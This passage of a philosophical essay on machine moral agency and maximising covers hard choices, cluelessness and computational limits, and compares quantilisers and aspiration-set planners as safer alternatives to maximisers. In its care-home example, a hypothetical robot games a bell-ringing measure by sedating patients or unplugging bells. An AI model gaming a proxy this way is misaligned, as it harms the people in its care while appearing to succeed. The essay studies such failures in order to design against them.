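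A critic might answer that designers intend their machine to do particular things, while evolution has no intentions. In Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and thinks the matter over before he acts. Suppose he has an exact double who reasons in the same way but whose egg formed by chance. It is hard to see how the goddess's intentions, thirty years earlier, could make only one of them a moral agent. Likewise, the company's plans for the flood robot don't settle whether it is a moral agent.

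Whether an agent can question its starting values seems more important than where they came from. A woman whose parents taught her to despise foreigners can come to see that they were wrong. The flood robot can't do anything comparable, but a machine that rewrites its own evaluations, like the one Campolo describes, perhaps could.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish three kinds of agency and argue that current AI systems lack even the most basic. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which swims towards food and away from poison, constantly adjusting its internal processes to keep itself alive. They say that an AI system optimises an outcome that people specified in advance, so its goals are more apparent than real.

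An autonomous agent also directs its own life. The values it acts on must be its own and not the result of manipulation or oppression, and it needs certain skills and attitudes, including self-respect. Formosa and colleagues list three requirements:

- The agent sets, changes and ranks its own goals.
- It has a real choice between worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can drink his drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but too meagre a one to make him the author of his life.
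- It can reflect critically on its values and revise them.

Current systems have been compared to people who grew up under severe oppression. Training data and human feedback impose values that these systems cannot examine and reject. A machine that learned its morality from examples, instead of being given a written value function, would therefore still face the objection that its values came from outside it.

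Most maximisers would pass one well-known test of autonomy too easily. In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that an autonomous person wants something and also wants to have that want. A maximiser asked whether it wants to keep its values will say yes, however bad they are, unless its value function favours a change. The flood robot would endorse counting its owner as three people. This supports the philosophers, also cited by Formosa and colleagues, who think endorsement is not enough for autonomy because oppressed people sometimes endorse the values that oppress them.

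A moral agent can guide its behaviour by moral requirements, and others can hold it responsible for meeting them. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent but not a moral one. On the standard view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know what morality requires, and both abilities involve consciousness. Formosa and colleagues leave open a weaker kind of moral agency without consciousness. A future machine might have it if it could identify the moral considerations in a wide range of unfamiliar situations and weigh competing principles. A toaster that deliberated about its duty to warn people of hot metal would not qualify, because it could do little else. Formosa and colleagues think the most promising design combines learning from cases with ethical principles that filter what the machine learns.

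Formosa and colleagues' distinction between a bacterium and a machine is weaker than their account of autonomy. Natural selection fixed the bacterium's goal of survival as firmly as a programmer fixes a robot's goal. They also point to the bacterium's body and its continual exchange with its surroundings. These distinguish it from a chatbot, but they have nothing to do with who set the goal, and a robot in a flood shares some of them. Their evidence about current systems comes largely from language models that respond to prompts and do not keep learning from experience. It applies less well to agents that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to act.

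### Judging agency by what a system does

In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a much less demanding account. On their account, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change how it behaves through experience). An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders called this "mind-less morality". A flood robot that learned from past rescues would qualify as a moral agent no matter where its value function came from.

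They separated accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, but responsible only if it also had the relevant intentional states. Investigators could then identify a robot as the source of a death without deciding whether it meant to kill.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise and blame. She points out that tornadoes also operate without human help, and nobody calls them agents. Floridi and Sanders can exclude tornadoes because tornadoes don't learn. But Véliz seems right that Floridi and Sanders's "accountability" is too thin to answer her objection. We can use it to decide which machine to switch off, which doesn't show that the machine made a moral judgement.

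The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models have *functional* free will. An agent has it if the best explanation of its behaviour requires assuming that it pursues goals, faces genuine alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela's examples are an imaginary assassin drone and Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager sets itself tasks, writes code to carry them out and tries again when the code fails. Martela does not claim that either is conscious.

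This answers the objection that such machines only react to instructions, but not the objection that their aims come from outside. Voyager's makers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and it picks its tasks by that fixed standard. Martela's drone also shows that functional free will has little to do with morality, because a machine could have it and use it to kill people.

### Acting for moral reasons

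In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first as follows:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore the weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

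The second premise has well-known supporters. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement is always about the particular case and uses no general principles.

Philosophical Disquisitions finds the first premise doubtful. A programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of cases, or might one day copy a human brain in silicon. Neither method requires anyone to write the principles down. Progress in language models since 2015 has strengthened this reply, because they handle many subtle moral distinctions that nobody listed for them.

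The argument from codifiability is a bigger problem for ranked rules than for maximising. A maximiser doesn't need a rule against lying that has a hundred exceptions, because it can treat each situation separately. It does need a value function, and McDowell's point applies to that function if it is written as a short formula, as Jeremy's designers did. But designers could instead train the function on examples.

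The second argument would apply even to a machine that judged perfectly. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which disputes it, Purves and his co-authors think it would be wrong to deploy weapons that make moral decisions as well as humans do. It runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude such as believing that something counts in favour of the act.
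3. Machines do not have such attitudes.
4. It is therefore wrong to let machines decide whom to kill.

They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but cannot appreciate the moral reasons behind them. They think that most of us would be uneasy about sending such a soldier into battle, and that an army of machines would be like an army of such soldiers.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example of the harm this unease might lead us to accept. A human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because she is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 wrongful attacks and the machine 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier because of her reasons must think that those reasons are worth 150 more wrongful attacks. But Purves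 and his co-authors accept that a big enough moral improvement could outweigh their objection, though they think the objection would remain.

Real soldiers also act from hatred or revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to deploy machines that cannot act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, human soldiers are preferable only if we imagine ideal ones.

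If the premise about attitudes is correct, no machine of the relevant kind acts for moral reasons, whatever rule it follows. If a value function can count as a machine's reason, maximising may have an advantage. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that a person deserves praise when her reasons for an act are the same as the reasons that make it right. Suppose consequentialism is true, so that trying to save the five is right because it has the best expected results. A robot that goes to them for that reason meets Arpaly's condition, but one that goes because they are in the nearest occupied house does not. If Hooker and Kim's theory is true instead, the maximiser also fails the condition, because its reason for choosing the act is not what makes the act right.

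### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz starts from a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in this sense, behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and insult its neighbours as people do, without ever feeling compassion or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, and that neither can be moral agents. Her argument has three main premises:

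1. A moral agent must understand moral reasons and be able to care about them.
2. Nobody can understand why it matters to hurt someone, or care about it, without having felt pain or pleasure.
3. We have no good evidence that algorithms feel anything.

Véliz considers a woman who asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but since it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Similarly, a robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping. For the robot, the person's aching arms are an instruction rather than a reason, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them. Véliz writes that the values of a machine without feeling would be at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

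That is close to a description of a value function, but Véliz objects to the machine's lack of feeling rather than to maximising, so changing its moral theory would make no difference. The objection applies equally to a robot that follows Kantian duties, one that learned its morals from stories, and even one that chose its own values. It would not apply to a maximiser that could feel.

Her more practical worry is that machines that imitate morality pursue stand-ins for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but there will always be another case that needs one. Designers have good reason to take this worry seriously, but it doesn't show that experience is necessary, because a robot that could feel pain might also misjudge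 what a child needs.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies the second premise. She imagines a team that must build a robot with every ability a moral agent needs, without giving it any experiences. She argues that the team could succeed because none of the four most important abilities requires experience. These abilities are acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality.

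Semler's argument about action examines beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, which leads her to bring her passport to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, and this desire doesn't have to feel like anything either. According to a popular theory that Semler cites, a state counts as a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action. On that theory, a robot could have desires without feelings.

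This directly challenges Véliz, who takes from Hume the view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. Hume's point may show that a moral agent needs something besides beliefs, but it does not follow that this must be a feeling. In a maximiser, the value function combines with estimates of probability to produce action, which is the role of desire in Semler's theory. So when the flood robot detects that five people are drowning, it acts.

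Véliz's claim about understanding has more support. Psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong but feel no guilt or sympathy, and many philosophers do not regard them as full moral agents. Since psychopaths do have experiences, she treats experience as necessary but not sufficient. But psychopaths may fail as moral agents either because they lack feelings such as guilt and sympathy or because other people's suffering has too little influence on what they do. A machine that gave suffering great weight in every decision would have the first deficiency but not the second. No human being has that combination, so we cannot learn which deficiency matters by observing humans.

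### Answering for a decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) develops the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that moral problems belong to particular people. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If doctors stop treating Zack, he will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. If they do everything possible, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

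Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow. Yet nobody would think badly of Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam can't hand over his decision. If he later comes to think it was wrong, the remorse will be his. The argument continues from there:

1. A moral decision must be a decision *for* somebody, who could feel remorse about it.
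2. We can make sense of remorse only in a being with a life, and with a face and body that could show the difference between real and pretended remorse.
3. Machines have nothing of this kind.
4. So machines don't make moral decisions, and the designers or users are responsible for what the machines do.

Adam's story supports the first premise better than the conclusion. It shows that *Adam* can't escape responsibility by consulting a machine, but it doesn't show whether a machine that acts by itself could face a moral problem of its own. To argue that it couldn't, Sparrow relies on the claim about faces and bodies. He argues that no amount of output from a machine could settle whether it really felt remorse. That doubt is especially reasonable about a language model, which was trained on many human apologies. But if its apologies can't count as evidence of remorse, they can't count as evidence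 against it either, so the argument is more a reason to withhold judgement than to deny that a machine can be a moral agent.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats blame as an engineering problem. A robot that must tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, so a useful one must be able to interpret people's blame and respond properly. This could make a robot answerable in a limited way, since it could explain a mistake and do better next time. Véliz would not accept that this amounts to accountability. She says locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. She also fears that blaming robots would let the people who built and deployed them escape blame, and would encourage recklessness.

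Sparrow extends his objection to every machine, however it is programmed or trained, but part of it applies especially well to maximisers. When the flood robot tries for the five and leaves the one person it was certain to save, it compares 2.5 with 1.0, and the person it left no longer counts in the calculation. A human rescuer who made the same choice might visit the family afterwards and feel that she owed them something, even if she was sure she had chosen rightly. An impartial maximiser would visit them only if the visit had the highest expected value of anything it could do at the time. Under a theory of duties, the robot can have broken one duty to fulfil a weightier one and still have something to make up for. A designer could put a value on making amends, but the robot would then be weighing a new act, still without treating the old one as having left a debt.

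Sparrow says that if a machine faces a moral problem its makers and users could not foresee, one or both become responsible for what it does. But it may be unfair to blame an engineer for a choice that no one could have predicted. Sparrow recognises that taking on such responsibility could be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high.

### Possible, but better not built

A person could reject all four objections and still think that nobody should build an artificial moral agent. Bryson (2018), in *Patiency is not a virtue*, assumes that ethics is the set of behaviour that maintains a society. Because societies keep remaking both their machines and their ethics, she argues that people must decide the moral status of AI rather than discover it. She thinks people could make machines that count as moral agents or as moral patients (beings to whom others have moral duties), but that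 doing either would be a mistake. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations.

Tonkens objected that a Kantian machine would be a free being made for other people's use. Bryson's argument does not require the machine to be free or to have any particular moral theory. It would apply just as much to a maximiser, if people proposed to treat it as a moral agent.

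Formosa and colleagues suggest that a being can be a moral patient only if it can consciously register that something is good or bad for it. On their view, a machine without consciousness might be a limited moral agent but not a moral patient, so people would have no new duties towards it. This might avoid part of the problem, although people might still use the machine to avoid blame. Floridi and Sanders had called an agent of this kind utterly unrealistic, arguing that nothing could affect it. Their reason seems mistaken, since a robot can be damaged without consciously registering the damage as bad.

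Someone who agrees with Bryson would see an advantage in a machine with a fixed value function, because it carries out its designers' judgement. If the flood robot saves its owner and lets five people drown, investigators can find the number 3 in its value function and ask the company why it is there. This works only while designers can roughly anticipate what the machine will have to decide. If AI Impacts is right that a good general-purpose machine must make its own moral judgements, following Bryson's advice would mean not building such machines, or not letting them act without someone who can answer for them.

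## Whether there is always a best act, and whether a machine could find it

Della Foresta's case for maximising depends on the claim that the machine always has a right act available. This is true only if its options always include at least one that no other option beats. The machine must also be able to find such an act in order to do it.

Ties are harmless, since the maximising rule permits either act. If two equally ill patients ring for the care robot at the same moment, it can pick one at random. Other cases are harder for a maximiser.

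### Options that neither tie nor rank

Suppose a patient can choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She may judge that neither is less painful, and it is tempting to conclude that they tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), has a test for this, which she calls the small-improvement argument:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
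3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would also be better than B.

Let A be the year of headaches, B the week of severe pain, and A+ the year of headaches less one day. The patient prefers A+ to A, but she may still judge that A+ is no better than B. If so, A and B were not tied, because improving A would have broken a tie.

Chang says such options are on a par, and she calls a choice between them a hard choice. She denies that missing information makes the choice hard, since the patient is the authority on what hurts her more. She also denies that the lack of a common unit makes it hard. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet anyone can see which contributes more to a good life.

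A value function cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the robot scores both treatments at −50, it has to score the shortened year slightly higher, say −49.9. It will then choose the shortened year over the week of pain, even though the patient judged that neither was better.

Some philosophers reply that one option is always at least as good as the other, and people just don't know which. The machine would then have an ordinary estimation problem. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) calls this a minority position and disagrees with it.

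A simpler reply for a maximiser is to choose any undominated act, meaning one with no better alternative. Neither treatment is better than the other, so the rule permits both. This keeps the rule usable, but the machine now needs a partial ranking instead of a value function, and a series of permitted choices can end badly. A robot that has booked the shortened year of headaches may swap it for the week of pain, which is no worse, and then swap the week for the full year of headaches, which is no worse than the week. The full year is worse than the shortened year it started with.

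In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang also objects to settling hard choices by tossing a coin. She thinks tossing a coin is acceptable when people are uncertain or cannot compare their options at all, but that in a hard choice people should commit themselves. Someone who commits to philosophy over law gives herself a new reason to be a philosopher. Wang thinks that whether it is acceptable to choose at random depends on the stakes. Picking Lisbon or Barcelona at random for a holiday seems fine, but it seems wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example to choose that way between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang's view is closer to how most people treat such choices.

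### Machines and hard choices

According to Wang, the methods engineers use for machines with several objectives cannot distinguish hard choices from easy ones. The more common method in many areas is to take a weighted sum of the objectives. A self-driving car scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by testing them in various scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Because each path gets a single number, no two paths can be on a par.

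The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option if another option does better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sending livers further gives sicker patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it increases the risk to the organ. The researchers identified the policies that this method discards and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

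But a choice between two undominated options need not be hard. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each does better on some objective, so Pareto optimisation keeps both, although nobody would hesitate between them. Pareto optimisation also keeps options that tie.

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and refer them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which her team is building simplified systems that do this. A recruitment system would flag two candidates with different strengths, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most. The committee's decision would also shape how the system treated later candidates. Wang doubts that asking a person is enough in many settings. For example, a car that selects a path many times a second cannot ask its passengers about each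 choice.

Goodman (2021) argues that parity sets hard limits on AI, because there are choices that AI cannot and should not resolve. Wang complains that Goodman and Chang do not specify which kinds of AI they mean, explain what goes wrong when a machine ignores hard choices, or make a constructive proposal. The Oxford project partly answers the last complaint. Chang illustrates the harm with an analogy in an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). A person whose well-meaning parents settled all her hard choices might never get a bad option, but she would become the person they wanted. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose someone's career, but a weaker reason to worry about a car choosing between two equally acceptable lanes.

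Wang treats language models separately because they can discuss several objectives and say that a choice is hard. An argument about optimisers does not apply to them directly.

A machine that recognised a hard choice would still have to resolve it. Wang thinks that it would have to change its own objectives to avoid picking arbitrarily, and that current machines lack the autonomy to do this. Parity might therefore leave room for a machine to choose its goals. The finality argument assumes that the present goal ranks every possible change, but if two lines of work are on a par by a machine's present objectives, those objectives may not count against a new commitment to one of them. They do not count in favour of it either, so the machine needs some other reason to commit. Chang thinks that humans, but not machines, can create that reason by an act of will.

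### No highest option

Sometimes a machine can rank all its options and still not find a best one, because for every option there is a better one. Suppose a machine that will never break down manages a charitable fund that grows by 5 per cent a year, while the cost of saving a life stays the same. If the machine spends everything this year, it saves 100 people. If it waits a year, it saves 105, and if it waits two years, about 110. Whichever year it picks, the next would have been better, so every choice is wrong under the maximising rule. Waiting forever is the worst policy, since it saves nobody.

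The lack of a best option matters less if the values approach a ceiling. When the options score 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on, the machine can stop early and lose almost nothing. The charitable fund has no ceiling, so wherever the machine stops, it could have done better by any factor. The only rule it can follow is to stop when the result is good enough.

Defenders of maximising can answer that every real machine has a last day. They can also multiply later lives by a discount factor, so that a life saved next year counts as 0.94 of a life saved now. Waiting a year is then worth 105 × 0.94, or 98.7, so the machine spends the money at once. Discounting solves the problem, but it makes people born later count for less, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality.

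Infinite values cause a different problem. Suppose a machine believes that one outcome would be infinitely good. One act has a 90 per cent chance of producing it and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. Both acts have infinite expected value, so the formula ranks them equally, although the first is obviously preferable. The formula also ranks an act with any chance of the infinite outcome above every act that is certain to do only finite good.

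The maximiser could compare the chances of the infinite outcome first and use finite values only to break ties. It would then choose the 90 per cent chance. But it would also abandon a drowning child to raise the chance of the infinite outcome by one in a trillion. Capping V prevents this but has the same drawback as capping a moral theory's scores.

### Consequences too remote to estimate

When the flood robot drives across town, it may delay a bus by a minute. A passenger gets home later and so conceives a different child, whose descendants affect millions of people over the centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used effects like these to argue against consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain that many of the most morally significant acts change who will exist, and that many trivial acts help to cause them. People can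 therefore foresee only a tiny part of what will happen. If rightness depends on all the consequences, they have almost no idea which acts are right.

The usual reply relies on expected value. The robot has no reason to think that delaying the bus is more likely to produce a future tyrant than to prevent one. If it treats both as equally likely, they cancel out, and the choice depends on what happens to the people in the flooded houses. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Lenman's paper, defends this reply. It adds that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can track it. That distinction may preserve maximising as a standard of rightness, but it doesn't help an engineer whose machine has to choose.

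A numerical example shows how worrying Lenman's point is and how far the reply succeeds. Suppose one act foreseeably saves one more life than another. Their remote effects also differ, by an unknown amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1,000 lives. If this amount follows a bell curve, the act with the higher expected value turns out better only about 50.04 per cent of the time. If the machine makes a million independent choices of this kind, the foreseeable gains add up to a million lives, while the standard deviation of the total remote effects grows only to a million. Maximising expected value then turns out better about 84 per cent of the time.

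*Clues for Consequentialists* also uses statistical theory to argue that Lenman is too pessimistic. Some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. A machine could follow a rule of thumb such as "rescue people from floods" without tracing the effects of each rescue.

These replies are less convincing when the remote effects are not random. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished between simple and complex cluelessness. In simple cases, like the delayed bus, nothing favours one remote outcome over another, and Greaves thinks the machine may treat them as equally likely. In complex cases, the machine has reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a machine planning a country's health spending may expect that saving more children will enlarge the population. This could make the country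 richer or exhaust its water, and the machine has no reason to assume that these effects are equally large. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even if the distinction holds, a machine entrusted with large decisions would often face complex cases.

### How long the search would take

Even a machine that could foresee everything might not have time to find the best act. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how the computation needed for a moral choice grows with the size of the problem. He first assumes that the machine has an oracle that instantly gives the value of any act or plan. To find the best single act, the machine consults the oracle once for each act, so doubling the number of acts roughly doubles the time.

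Plans that combine several acts are much harder to evaluate. The value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts, so the machine has to evaluate every combination. With *n* possible acts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If the order of the acts also matters, as it usually does in a rescue, the number grows even faster.

| Possible acts | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
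| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A flood robot with 20 possible tasks that checked a billion ordered plans a second would need about 210 years.

Without the oracle, the machine also has to predict results. One way is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Finding exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. If the machine sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, which means no program can do it in every case.

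Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is true if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best act in every situation. But these results concern the worst cases. A robot with four possible tasks has only 64 plans to check, and many larger problems have a structure that a program can exploit. For instance, prediction is easy in a Bayesian network whose connections form a simple chain.

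Stenseke finds similar difficulties for machines that follow rules or learn virtues, so the results also don't favour a rival theory. The results don't count against maximising as a standard of rightness either, but they do mean that engineers need shortcuts, and a shortcut needs its own justification. If the best plan is worth 100 and the robot's quick method finds one worth 50, somebody has to decide whether 50 is acceptable.

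### Maximising a stand-in for value

A machine can usually measure only a stand-in for what its designers care about. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of a hiring program that looks for the best candidate by comparing applicants' CVs with those of current employees. The program marks down good applicants who don't resemble the existing staff. Chang argues that no non-evaluative stand-in can track a value across a wide range of circumstances. The hiring case shows only that stand-ins can fail, but the risk increases as a machine gets better at maximising.

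Suppose a care home measures how peaceful its nights are by how rarely patients ring their bells. It has a list of 1,000 night plans that nurses have followed. One of them, from a shameful night years ago, was to sedate every patient.

| Plan | Number on the list | Bell score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounds | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Careful rounds | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| Very attentive rounds | 99 | 70 | 70 |
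| Sedate everybody | 1 | 100 | −1,000 |

The score is exactly right for 999 of the plans. A robot that looks at ten random plans and chooses the one with the highest score has only a 1 per cent chance of including the sedation plan. A robot that examines all 1,000 chooses it every time. The full search lowers the true value of the chosen plan because the highest-scoring plan is also the one whose score has the largest error.

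The same thing happens when a value function omits something. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a machine that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Any plan that makes a little more money is better by its value function, however much damage the plan does.

A maximiser can reply that the robot should have maximised the expected true value instead of the score. If it had thought a score of 100 was far more likely to come from sedated patients than from contented ones, it would have avoided the plan. This is correct, but the robot can make that adjustment only if it has some idea of what the measure leaves out.

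### Good enough, the top tenth or a target range

There are three main alternatives to taking the highest score, and the night plans show how they differ.

A satisficer accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 65, it may choose any of the 99 very attentive plans or the sedation plan. Satisficing permits the maximiser's choice without requiring it, so its safety depends on how the machine searches. A machine that stops at the first acceptable plan it finds will probably be safe. Satisficing can also seem perverse when the measure is accurate, because a robot that could comfort twice as many patients without any drawback would be allowed not to.

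Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the quantiliser in a paper that the MIRI post announces. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which is a set of acts with a probability for each. The designers trust this distribution because, for example, it reflects what people normally do. The quantiliser ranks the acts by expected value, keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by probability, and picks one of the remaining acts at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

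If *q* is 0.1 and every plan on the list is equally likely, the robot picks from the top 100 plans, which are the 99 very attentive ones and the sedation plan. Its expected true value is 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 59.3. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the top ten, and the expected true value falls to 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −37.

The method limits risk because no act becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Sedating everybody had a chance of one in 1,000 when the robot copied a random nurse, so with *q* at 0.1 its chance is at most one in 100. A plan that no nurse has ever followed has no chance of being chosen, however high its score. As *Explained simply quantilizers* puts it, the machine gives up some capability for safety, and the designer can adjust the fraction to suit the risk. The designer still needs a good base distribution, though. Small risks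 also accumulate, so a robot that draws a new plan every night from the top tenth could have about a 63 per cent chance of sedating everybody at least once in 100 nights.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the machine a target range, called an aspiration set. In their example, a shopper wants exactly ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The machine tracks the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost, without ever combining them into one score. Its task is to keep the expected totals inside the target range, not to maximize them.

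The planner first uses a few reference policies to work out some expected totals that it can achieve from each situation. It needs two reference policies for one measure, and *d* + 1 for *d* measures. At each step it selects several possible actions and gives each a target that the action can meet. It then chooses among them with probabilities that keep the average target inside the overall range. After seeing the result, it sets a new target for the rest of the task and repeats the process.

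Suppose the care home wants a bell score of 60 to 70. Ordinary rounds score 50 and very attentive rounds score 70, so a robot that does ordinary rounds on a quarter of nights and very attentive rounds on the rest has an expected score of 65 and a true value of 65. A robot that does ordinary rounds on 70 per cent of nights and sedates everybody on the other 30 per cent also has an expected score of 65 (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 100), but its true value is −265.

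Dima and colleagues' guarantee covers only expected totals, so it permits this mixture. The care home could add a second measure, the number of unprescribed sedatives given, with a target of zero. Because the number can't be negative, an average of zero means the robot never gives any.

| Method | Expected bell score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random nurse | 56.0 | 54.9 |
| Maximise the score | 100 | −1,000 |
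| Satisfice with a threshold of 65 | 70 or 100 | 70 or −1,000 |
| Quantilise with *q* = 0.1 | 70.3 | 59.3 |
| Quantilise with *q* = 0.01 | 73 | −37 |
| Aim for 60 to 70, with no unprescribed sedatives | 60 to 70 | 60 to 70 |

The target range does best here partly because the designer already knew about sedatives. A robot that could unplug the bells on some nights would meet both targets and leave patients without help. Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom a range allows to prefer cautious actions, which might avoid some dangers that no designer has listed. Their planner also needs an accurate model of a world that has finitely many situations, all fully visible, and never returns to an earlier one. The quantiliser can work without a list of dangers, but only if the people it imitates seldom do anything terrible.

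### Whether a rational agent has to maximise

If rational agents had to maximise expected value, these alternatives would be irrational, and we might expect an intelligent machine to abandon them. Omohundro and others have argued that an agent that doesn't maximise can be led into a sure loss. Suppose a robot prefers a van to a truck, a truck to a boat and a boat to a van, and will pay one euro for each swap it likes. It starts with the van and pays for the boat, then the truck, then the van again. It now has the same van and three euros less, and a trader can repeat this until the robot has no money.

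The argument draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent acts as though it maximised the expected value of some function. One condition, transitivity, rules out cycles like the robot's. Another, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out parity. The argument works only if an agent that breaks any one of the conditions is open to a sure loss.

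The case against cycles is strong, but the case for completeness is much weaker. The robot that swapped the shortened year of headaches for the week of pain, and then for the full year, ended up worse off. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The robot may still swap the shortened year for the week, but it will then refuse the full year because it has already given up the shortened one, which was better.

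This robot doesn't have a complete ranking. On another day it might start with the week of pain, never see the shortened year, and accept the full year. No ranking that puts the shortened year above the full one fits its behaviour on both days. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected value to avoid choosing strategies worse than others available to it.

Defenders of the argument reply that he defines such theorems too narrowly. They say a theorem need only show that an agent that avoids defeating itself in a particular way is consistent in a particular way. Such results exist, but they don't show that the robot has to rank the two treatments.

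Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument as a way to predict what advanced AI will do. Harris's summary divides the argument into three claims, all of which Bales thinks are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it.

There are good reasons to doubt each claim. A machine may never meet a trader who can exploit its inconsistency, and removing every inconsistency could use more resources than it saves. Thornley's policy counts against the second claim. The third fails unless people also know the machine's value function.

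Even if a value function describes everything a machine does, the machine may not contain that function. *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* distinguishes the goals an agent represents internally from those an observer infers from its behaviour. A function that describes the behaviour may be too complex for the agent to store, and then the agent cannot be using it to choose. The finality argument is about a machine that consults its value function when it considers changing its goals, so it doesn't automatically apply to a machine that only behaves as though it had one.

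## What current AI systems show about maximising and goal choice

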